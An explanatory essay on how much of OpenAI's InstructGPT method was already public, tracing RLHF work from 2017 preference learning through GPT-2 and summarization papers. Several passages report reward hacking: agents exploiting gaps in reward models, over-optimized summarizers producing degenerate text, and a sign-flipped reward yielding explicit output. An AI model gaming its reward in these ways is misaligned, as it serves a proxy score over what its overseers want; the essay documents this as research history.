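# How much of the InstructGPT method was already public: earlier and parallel work on training language models with human feedback

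## The InstructGPT method and the question of what its publication added

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made by further training an earlier model, GPT-3, to follow instructions. For this training, people wrote example answers and judged which of several machine-written answers was best. OpenAI announced the models in a blog post, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the full technical account.

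In the post, OpenAI calls the core of the method "an existing technique", and Ouyang and colleagues write that they follow two earlier papers, which had applied the same procedure to continuing a text in a given style and to summarizing. That leaves open how much outsiders learned from the publication of InstructGPT that they did not already know or would not soon have learned from somebody else. The question matters beyond OpenAI because researchers sometimes defend publishing risky work by arguing that another group was about to publish the same thing.

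### What GPT-3 did with an instruction

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text from the internet. A model with only this training is called a pretrained language model. To produce text, it picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nothing in this process marks an instruction as something to carry out, so the model continues it like the opening of any other document.

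On the web, a line such as "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences" could appear in a list of similar exercises, so the likely continuation is another exercise. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, GPT-3 followed this line with requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, to which GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments. Asked what a certain list did in a piece of code, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate this behavior, but they did not select among the outputs.

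GPT-3 often had the ability needed to follow an instruction, and it answered the question about the code roughly half the time. Users also learned to write a request as an unfinished document. Instead of asking for baby names, a user would type the heading "Baby name ideas for a boy", then a numbered list with two names filled in and the third left blank. They also put a few worked examples before a request. For their own comparison with GPT-3, two InstructGPT researchers held a contest in which each spent an hour looking for the opening text that best got the model to follow instructions.

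OpenAI describes the new training as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. This training used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data that had gone into pretraining. A company that already owned a large pretrained model would therefore have needed little additional computing power, but it would have needed the procedure and people to judge the model's outputs.

### One prompt through the three steps

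The technique that OpenAI calls existing is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning a system tries things out, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned more. In RLHF the reward comes from a model of human judgment. InstructGPT combines this with an earlier stage of plain imitation, which makes three steps in all. The moon-landing prompt can serve to illustrate them, with invented answers. (OpenAI built a separate dataset for each step, so a real prompt need not have gone through all three.)

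First, a contractor reads the prompt and writes a good answer, called a demonstration. It might be three short sentences about astronauts who flew to the moon in a rocket and walked around on it. GPT-3 then trains on the prompt followed by the demonstration. It still learns to predict the next token, but because the text now always shows an instruction and then a response, a response becomes the likely continuation. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, and Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for it.

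In step two, the SFT model writes several answers to the moon prompt. One is accurate but full of orbital mechanics, one is simple and correct, one is charming but false, and one digresses into gravity. A contractor ranks them from best to worst. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking was broken down into pairwise comparisons. A second model, the reward model, trains on these comparisons until it tends to give the preferred answer the higher score. It can then score answers that no person has read. The judgments are noisy, because the contractors, about 40 people, agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. This step used about 33,000 prompts.

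The last step runs without human input. The SFT model writes an answer to the moon prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over about 31,000 prompts. Because the reward model only approximates human preferences, training too hard on its score may produce answers that score well but read badly. OpenAI therefore subtracts from the reward a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. For the main version of InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixes in some of GPT-3's original training text to keep the model from getting worse at other tasks.

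Steps two and three can be repeated with new comparisons of the improved model's answers, but most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues used came from the SFT models.

### The product came before the paper

OpenAI needed instructions to train a model on, but customers of its API (the interface through which outside programmers send text to OpenAI's models) rarely sent GPT-3 any. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors wrote the first prompts, basing some on the uses people had described when they applied for access. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on demonstrations for these prompts, using only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and says it released the model on the API in January 2021.

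Customers who used this model in the Playground, OpenAI's page for trying out its models, saw a notice that the company might train on what they typed. Their prompts later made up about four fifths of the training prompts for the reward model and all of those for the PPO step. An outside group that copied the procedure would have lacked such a supply of real requests unless it ran a similar service.

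Programmers could use an instruction-following GPT-3 for a year before OpenAI published the three steps of the InstructGPT method. OpenAI (2021) listed the "Instruct Series" among the past year's improvements when it dropped the API's waiting list on 18 November 2021. On 27 January 2022, it explained the three steps in a blog post and made InstructGPT the default on the API. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* appeared on a public preprint server five weeks later, on 4 March 2022, although OpenAI had already thanked "our paper co-authors" in the blog post.

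People who had only used the API could not have worked out from it how OpenAI trained the models. In a footnote to its post, OpenAI said it had trained the deployed models with a "similar but slightly different" method, which it promised to describe in a later publication, but hardly anybody noticed. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a user who had closely studied one of these models, text-davinci-002, recalls talking for months with dozens of people about its odd behaviour "due to RLHF" without anyone contradicting them. A commenter then pointed to a description that OpenAI had just released, according to which text-davinci-002 was trained by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had given the top mark, while text-davinci-003 was trained by RLHF with PPO. The measurements that Ouyang and colleagues report are therefore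 of the models in their paper, not the deployed ones.

### Counterfactual disclosure

A publication's counterfactual disclosure is what outsiders learned from it that they didn't already know and wouldn't soon have learned anyway. It can be small even for a famous paper, if the contents had already been published or other groups were about to publish them.

A closely related concept comes from Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which deals with the question whether publishing AI research helps or hinders its misuse. They wrote after a quarrel over GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. In 2019 OpenAI had at first withheld the larger versions for fear of misuse, and two master's students at Brown University had replicated the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe's term is "counterfactual possession",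 which they define as the case where a would-be attacker obtains the relevant knowledge even without publication. They name three routes to it:

- independent discovery, where the attacker works the thing out alone;
- sharing among potential attackers, which spreads whatever one of them has found;
- counterfactual publication, where a different group publishes the same research soon afterwards, or the earlier literature already contains most of it.

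A publication changes less when outsiders are more likely to have gained the knowledge without it, which is called counterfactual possession. Shevlane and Dafoe focus on deliberate misuse. They weigh the help a paper gives attackers against the help it gives defenders, and leave out the general benefits of open science. But their reasoning about who would have known what without publication also applies to rival companies and university groups, the outsiders most likely to want a method like InstructGPT.

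Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should not consider whether someone else would publish the same work anyway. They should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The worry seems to be that if every group justifies publishing on the grounds that another group would, all of them will publish and none will feel responsible. For a similar reason, Shevlane and Dafoe advise against judging a paper without considering the methods that will build on it. A series of ten papers can add up to a great deal even when each adds only a little to the one before. If their argument is right, how much InstructGPT disclosed is a separate question from whether OpenAI was right to publish it, and a finding that it disclosed little would not settle the second question in OpenAI's favor.

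A publication can also disclose several things that are useful to different people. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a strong scientific insight matters most to capable researchers who could not quite have reached it alone. Code matters more to less capable researchers, and the trained model matters more to those who cannot pay for the training. They say the actors who gain the most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. For a training method, it helps to separate five things that a paper can disclose.

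The idea is just that a language model could be trained on human judgments of its output. A working procedure is a set of steps that a competent engineer could follow, including the order of training, the quantity to optimize and the sizes of the models. Evidence that it works at scale consists of measurements on a large model, using the kind of requests that real users make. Code and data are the actual programs, demonstrations and comparisons. Practical know-how is what a team learns by doing the work, such as how to choose and brief contractors, or which settings make a training run fail.

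Ouyang and colleagues released samples of their models' outputs on public test tasks, but not the human data or the trained models. They did share some know-how in the paper. They report, for instance, that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could be unstable, and that they used one with 6 billion instead. Know-how can also leave a company without any publication, when people change jobs. By the time the paper came out, two of its authors had left OpenAI, Amanda Askell for the rival company Anthropic and Paul Christiano for the Alignment Research Center.

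A paper can add important evidence for an idea that is already public. Suppose a chemist publishes the recipe for a compound that should lower blood pressure, and nobody takes it further. Ten years later, a company tests the compound on five thousand patients and reports that it works. The company's paper contains no new idea or recipe, but every other drug maker now knows that the compound is worth the money. The InstructGPT paper is somewhat similar, since its most striking claim is a measurement: labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

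How large the counterfactual disclosure was can be put to three tests, and the result may differ for each of the five things.

*Was it published before?* This question is the easiest to settle because papers are dated, but publication does not guarantee uptake. Shevlane and Dafoe count attentiveness and comprehension among the conditions for a reader to benefit, and people who wanted a general assistant may have missed a method that appeared in a paper about summarizing.

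Another group appears to have been working on the same method in parallel. In the March 2022 version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues mention one such project, by Askell and colleagues in 2021, and describe it as a study of simple baselines for language assistants. In the later conference version, they add a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues and credit both projects with training models by RLHF. This looks like independent discovery, but Askell also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and work by a group that includes former colleagues is weaker evidence of what strangers would have found.

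How much the InstructGPT paper disclosed depends on how much later others would have published the same thing without it. If the delay would have been two months, the paper disclosed very little; if three years, it disclosed a lot. Nobody can observe this delay directly. The best available substitute is the gap between InstructGPT and the nearest comparable work from elsewhere, but this probably underestimates the delay, since a group that published after January 2022 could have read OpenAI's post first. Projects that can be shown to have been under way before then are much better evidence.

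## 2017 to 2019: learning rewards from human comparisons, from Atari games to GPT-2

The reward model and the reinforcement learning in InstructGPT go back to experiments with video games and simulated robots. In a game the score can serve as the reward, but for many other tasks nobody knows how to write a reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define success from the robot's sensor readings, and a roughly right definition often leads to behavior that scores well but isn't what anybody wanted. People could demonstrate the task instead, but they have trouble showing how to move a body very unlike their own. They can still watch two attempts and say which is better.

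### Learning from pairs of clips

The method of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes at the same time. In the first, an agent (the neural network that plays the game or controls the robot) acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward from a second network, the reward model. The second process cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behavior and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or clicks "can't tell". The third process trains the reward model on all the choices so far. As the agent's behavior changes, the person compares clips of the new behavior.

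To learn from a choice, the reward model needs a link between its scores and human preferences. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be its scores for clips A and B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the person did choose A, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

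$$-\log \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person picks A is 0.73. If the person picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person picks B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores almost three times as hard. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability and the same loss, because only the difference matters. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores before passing them to the agent.

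Statisticians call the formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. InstructGPT's reward model trains on the same loss, but compares answers instead of clips.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to do nearly as well as one that received the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved on most of them, but in Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than the same kind of agent trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the score rises only when the agent overtakes one. The researchers also taught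 a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in less than an hour.

Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments with human feedback took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labor at the American minimum wage. The low cost of labor was their main point, since feedback on every action would have been far too expensive.

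Christiano and colleagues also reported a negative result that mattered a good deal for later work. When they trained the reward model only on clips from the start of training, it captured only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited what it missed. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The researchers concluded that people generally have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

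Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. They claimed as new only the step to deep neural networks and much harder tasks. Three of the six researchers worked at DeepMind, so a second large laboratory knew the method first-hand from the beginning. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues, also from OpenAI and DeepMind, added an imitation stage before it. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that they first trained the agent on human demonstrations and then used preferences. InstructGPT's three steps follow the same order, but Ibarz and colleagues applied it to Atari games.

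### Human judgments as rewards for text

Language researchers also had trouble with rewards. For years they had used reinforcement learning to train translation and summarization systems, but mostly with automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an output shares with a human-written text. In 2018 and 2019, several university groups replaced these scores with human reactions.

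In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler trained a reward model on ratings of only 800 German-to-English translations. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised their translation system's BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1.

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained chatbots on 14,232 recorded exchanges, rewarding them for signs that people were enjoying the conversation, such as cheerful replies, laughter and more typing. A penalty for departing from a pretrained model made these chatbots clearly better than ones trained by other reinforcement learning methods, but people did not rate their quality higher than the pretrained model's.

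In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. In small tests, three to five readers gave higher ratings to summarizers trained with this reward than to those trained with ROUGE.

These papers are some evidence of what outsiders would have done without OpenAI, although Kreutzer and colleagues took their pairwise loss from the 2017 paper. Böhm and colleagues used the same loss and cited Kreutzer and colleagues, but not the 2017 paper. They came closest to independently discovering the combination of a learned reward and reinforcement learning for summaries. All three groups worked with comparatively small, specialized systems, and none used reinforcement learning on a large general-purpose language model.

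### From a failed prototype to GPT-2

Christiano wanted to move on to language models immediately. By his later account, he built a prototype in mid-2017 with the help of his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford. It used LSTMs, a type of neural network common in language work before transformers, which GPT-2 and GPT-3 use. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had meant to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI that year, and it completed the first project in 2019, after building a good deal of infrastructure while other colleagues were still working on GPT-2. The procedure already existed in mid-2017, so the quality of the language models and the engineering around them probably caused the delay, and any outsider would have faced it too.

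In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 separately for four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a book excerpt, either in a positive and happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

Labelers from Scale AI saw four outputs for each prompt and picked the best. The loss extends the pairwise formula from two outputs to four. If the chosen output has a score of 1.2 and the other three have 0.2 each, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.48, compared with 0.73 if there were only one other output. The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a single number, so it did not have to learn English from the comparisons. PPO then trained another copy of GPT-2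 on two million of its own outputs, each scored by the reward model.

### The KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues already guarded against high-scoring but poor text with the KL penalty that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. They trained GPT-2 on the reward model's score minus this penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The model in training assigns the output probability $\pi(y|x)$, the model it started from assigns it probability $\rho(y|x)$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The term is called a KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the outputs of the model in training, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

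The team used $\beta = 0.1$ for news articles. If the reward model gave a summary a score of 2.0, but the model in training was 1,000 times as likely to write it as the original model, the penalty would be 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 0.69. The final reward would be 1.31. A second summary with a score of 1.8 that had become only five times as likely would have a penalty of 0.16 and a final reward of 1.64. The second summary would therefore get the higher final reward, despite its lower score from the reward model.

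With this penalty the best possible model does not put all its probability on the output with the top score. Its probabilities are proportional to

$$\rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

that is, to the original probabilities multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. At $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.2 in score makes one output about seven times as likely relative to another as it was before.

Ziegler and colleagues credit the penalty to two papers by Jaques and colleagues, the one on dialogue and another from 2017. So this part of InstructGPT had a published source outside the research on human comparisons. Without the penalty, the chatbots of Jaques and colleagues asked a question at every turn and used the maximum number of words, because their reward included a bonus for questions. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 without the penalty to score well on an automatic measure of positive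 sentiment, it produced strings like "easily easily easily!"

### What the comparisons taught GPT-2

On the two style tasks, labelers preferred the continuations of a model trained with 5,000 comparisons to those of the original model in 88 percent of cases for positive tone and 86 percent for description. Using 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement. Collecting all the comparisons before training worked as well as continuing to collect them during training.

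The summarization models used up to 60,000 comparisons, and here it did help to keep collecting them during training. In this online setup, people judged the current model's outputs throughout the PPO run, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. For Reddit posts, labelers preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of a model trained only on comparisons collected at the start. The preference rate is 64 percent in the paper's results table but 71 percent in its introduction.

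Labelers preferred the model's summaries to ones people had written for the same texts in 96 percent of cases for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news. But they slightly preferred another method, which was to copy the first three sentences of the source. The model had learned to do something similar. It copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news, though it skipped greetings and other preamble.

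Part of the explanation is that labelers were told to mark down false statements but were not told to mark down copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves, they found 26 and 29 accurate ones from the copying model, against 8 and 19 from a model trained only to imitate the reference summaries. Ziegler and colleagues also suspect that some labelers simply looked for copied sentences because this was quick. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that accompanied the paper, concedes that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own". The high preference rates are weak evidence of quality in any case, since people from the same company supplied both the training comparisons and the final evaluations.

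The judgments were also noisy. When choosing the best of four outputs, two of the researchers agreed about 60 percent of the time, and a researcher and a labeler agreed only around 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Early evidence was mixed on whether asking for ratings instead of choices would help. Christiano and colleagues had found that people compare more consistently than they score. Kreutzer and colleagues found little difference in consistency, and got better translations from a reward model trained on five-point ratings than from one trained on choices between pairs. Böhm and colleagues had only ratings, but their reward model did better when they converted these into pairs.

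*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later objected that OpenAI's papers advertised pairwise preferences although "the reliability of the signal has not been evaluated". That is a little unfair to Ziegler and colleagues, who published their poor agreement rates. They had also tried ratings from 1 to 10 but dropped them because good labelers used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the model changed. But they did not publish a systematic comparison of the two formats, so readers could not tell how much of the noise came from the format and how much from the task.

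During work on the sentiment task, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model received higher rewards for worse text. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and together the two changes kept the model's output close to natural English. Because the instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production.

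### The method at the end of 2019

Steps two and three of InstructGPT were in print by September 2019, for a pretrained language model and with the same algorithm and penalty. Step one was there too, in an easily overlooked variant. Ziegler and colleagues trained some copies of GPT-2 to imitate the datasets' reference summaries before running reinforcement learning on them, which makes all three steps in order. These models had the best ROUGE scores of any the team trained, and they copied far less, 6 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 30 percent for news. But they made many more false statements, and labelers preferred the models without the supervised stage in 80 percent of cases on Reddit posts and 74 percent on news. Someone choosing a method from this paper would therefore probably have left out step one.

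The largest gap between this work and InstructGPT was that each model was trained for one fixed task, so users could not type a new request and expect the model to carry it out. The supervised examples were summaries from existing datasets, and none of the prompts came from customers. The GPT-2 model had less than half a percent of GPT-3's parameters. Ziegler and colleagues did not test whether the training damaged its other abilities, and they did not mix in pretraining text to prevent such damage. They called their results "mixed", which gave companies little reason yet to spend money on the method.

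The team released code for a smaller model and reported that sharing parameters between the reward model and the language model had not worked, because 60,000 comparisons were too few to balance two million PPO outputs. They also advised against their own online setup, in which labelers compared outputs while the model trained. A fault in any part of it stopped the whole run, and by the time Scale AI had identified a careless labeler, the reward model could already have trained on some of that person's judgments. They recommended working in batches instead, by collecting comparisons, training the reward model, keeping it fixed while PPO runs, and then repeating the cycle with the new outputs. They blamed the disappointing summaries mainly on the quality of the human data, which they expected to improve once labelers no longer had to keep up with a model as it trained.

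## 2020 and 2021: OpenAI's summarization and web-browsing papers

A year after OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried summarization again with larger models and much closer supervision of the labelers, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The InstructGPT team followed this paper, which was the closest public work to InstructGPT before 2022. Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu, the first two names on the InstructGPT paper, were among the main authors of the 2020 paper.

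### The three steps, applied to Reddit posts

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues started with a public dataset of about three million such posts. They removed duplicates, posts on certain sensitive topics, and posts whose summaries were shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48. This left 123,169 posts, around two thirds of them about relationships. The researchers decided against training on news articles because an article's first three sentences already make a summary that is hard to improve on.

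The researchers began with two pretrained models in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and trained each to write the poster's own summary when given the post. This is the same supervised fine-tuning as in InstructGPT's first step, except that the demonstrations were already in the dataset and varied a lot in quality. Including this stage was a change from the GPT-2 experiments, where labelers had preferred models that skipped it.

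For the second step, labelers saw a post with two summaries and chose the better one. Some summaries came from the original posters and others from various versions of the model. The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had already used up to 60,000 for a single summarization task, with labelers choosing among four outputs each time instead of two. The better results of 2020 therefore didn't come from having many more judgments.

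The researchers started the reward model as a copy of the supervised model and trained it with the pairwise loss from 2017. They then shifted its scores so that the posters' own summaries averaged zero. Finally, they used PPO with a KL penalty to train another copy of the supervised model on a million of its own summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues made one new change to PPO by giving the value function its own network, so that early updates to it would not damage what the language model had learned in pretraining. The value function predicts how much reward a half-written summary will eventually earn. PPO compares the actual reward with this prediction to determine whether the model's choices turned out better or worse than expected. Ziegler and colleagues had used one shared network for writing and predicting. In a direct test, separate networks earned clearly more reward but used more memory.

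### Win rates on Reddit and on news

Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the posters' own summaries 61 percent of the time. A supervised model ten times as large reached only 43 percent. This 2020 result was a precedent for InstructGPT's most striking finding, that people preferred a small model trained on feedback to a far larger one trained without it. The larger model was ten times the size of the smaller one in the summarization paper and more than a hundred times the size in the InstructGPT paper. But the larger model in 2020 was a stronger baseline in one respect, because it had supervised training for exactly this task.

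The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, at about 70 percent. Some of this came from length, because the trained models wrote longer summaries and labelers tended to reward the extra information. A statistical correction for length lowered the rate to about 65 percent.

Posters' summaries are not a very high standard, since labelers gave them full marks only 23 percent of the time. The supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model got full marks 20 percent of the time, and the model trained with feedback got them 45 percent of the time. The model trained with feedback also relied less on copying than the GPT-2 models had. By a measure based on matching word pairs, it copied slightly less from the post than the supervised model did.

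Stiennon and colleagues then gave the models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without any further training. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7:

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, pretraining only | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
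| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B Google model, supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Supervised training on Reddit posts did not improve the model's news summaries and may have made them worse. Training on human comparisons of Reddit summaries made its news summaries nearly as good as those of a model trained on news, although they were little more than half as long. This was early evidence that what a model learns from human comparisons can carry over to texts the labelers never judged. A general assistant depends on this because no set of comparisons can cover every request.

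The article's first three sentences still got the highest rating. To find out why, the researchers looked at 20 cases in which labelers had rated the copied sentences at least three points above the reference summary. The labelers were right to prefer the copied sentences, because thirteen of the reference summaries left out a key point and ten contained information that was not in the article. The news sites had probably written the reference summaries as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline.

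Nobody tested what the same effort would have achieved if labelers had written summaries instead of comparing them. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time. A supervised model trained on excellent summaries written in those hours might have done much better than one trained on whatever Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues considered this baseline too expensive. The reinforcement learning also required a lot of computation, about 320 GPU-days for the larger model (a GPU is the type of processor used for such training).

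### Optimizing too hard against the reward model

A reward model is trained on a limited number of judgments about a limited range of texts. PPO trains the language model to score as high as possible, which tends to push it towards unusual texts that no labeler has judged, where the score is less reliable. Researchers call the result over-optimization, meaning that the score keeps rising while the quality falls.

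Stiennon and colleagues measured this by training several copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter model against the same reward model. Each copy had a different weight on the KL penalty, so some moved much further from the supervised model than others. Labelers then compared each copy's summaries with the posters' own. Summaries improved as copies moved a little way from the supervised model. When copies moved further, labelers liked their summaries less, although the reward model predicted more improvement. For the copies that moved furthest, the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences.

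KL divergence is one measure of this distance. The final 6.7-billion-parameter model had a divergence of 14 from its supervised starting point, so on geometric average it was $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, times as likely as the supervised model to write its own summaries. For a 40-token summary, that is a factor of only about 1.4 per token. The most extreme copy in the experiment had a divergence of 250, or a factor of about 500 per token at the same length.

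This extreme copy wrote some strange summaries. One poster had said that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The model's summary began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It used much the same template for posts about a landlord who had not repaired a fridge and a roommate who kept the rent. Each summary began with somebody doing something "stubbornly" and ended with a misspelled plea for help. The gist of each post was still recognizable, so the reward model was still of some use. It had apparently given high scores to certain features of a Reddit summary, and PPO had combined them all.

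In other tests, the reward model nearly always gave a summary a lower score after the researchers had swapped the roles of the people in it, which showed that it was sensitive to meaning. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76 percent of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63 or 66 percent of the time (the paper gives both figures). The model also had trouble with repetition, scoring a post's title printed twice in a row above the title printed once in about four cases out of ten.

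The researchers also compared their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure of summary quality. They used best-of-n, a method that needs no further training of the language model: draw n summaries from the supervised model, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. The choice depends more heavily on the score as n grows, and they tried values up to 2,048. When they used ROUGE as the score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

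Best-of-n also moves the output away from the supervised model, but by a known and modest amount. Its KL divergence is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which comes to 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512. PPO went much further, to 14 and 18 in the two final models. When Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n and PPO at the same average reward, labelers found the summaries similarly good. PPO had therefore moved further from the supervised model without writing better summaries than best-of-n at that level of reward.

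Anyone who copied the method could learn from this that they cannot tell from the reward score when to stop training. People have to judge outputs from several training runs, or from several points in the same run. Ouyang and colleagues faced the same problem when they trained InstructGPT, but the experiment that measured it had been public for more than a year.

### Hiring, training and checking labelers

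Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019 that their labelers looked for something other than what the researchers wanted. Stiennon and colleagues describe at length how they dealt with this problem, sharing practical know-how that research papers often leave out.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, and discussed the disagreements. They used these discussions to write instructions for a larger group, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of posts. For some posts, the labelers immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid by the hour so that nobody had a financial reason to hurry, and they built their own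 website for the work.

Before seeing the post, a labeler read each summary by itself and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeler then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. About 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could calculate agreement rates and show labelers where they differed from others. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours, made occasional video calls and dismissed the weakest performers.

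Most batches also included some comparisons between summaries from the same supervised model and the posters' own summaries. The preference rate for this pair stayed about the same over the months. A change would have been a sign that the labelers' standards were drifting.

On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, which is effectively equal given the margins of error. In 2019 labelers and researchers had agreed only around 40 percent of the time, but that rate is not directly comparable because they were choosing among four outputs instead of two. Still, the labelers had clearly come much closer to the researchers' own level of consistency.

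Some of the findings would have saved money for anyone copying the method. A majority vote of three labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single labeler, but the team usually collected only one judgment per pair so that it could cover more pairs. Leaving out low-confidence judgments, or labelers with low agreement rates, did not improve the reward model. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

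The paper includes the main training settings and excerpts from the labelers' instructions. OpenAI also released all 64,832 comparisons and code for running the 1.3-billion-parameter models. A group with its own pretrained model could therefore train a reward model for summaries of Reddit posts without hiring labelers.

### Whole books and the largest GPT-3

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, September 2021) applied the method to the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. It studied how people could supervise a model on tasks too long or difficult for them to judge directly. Labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it, so collecting judgments on whole books would have been extremely expensive.

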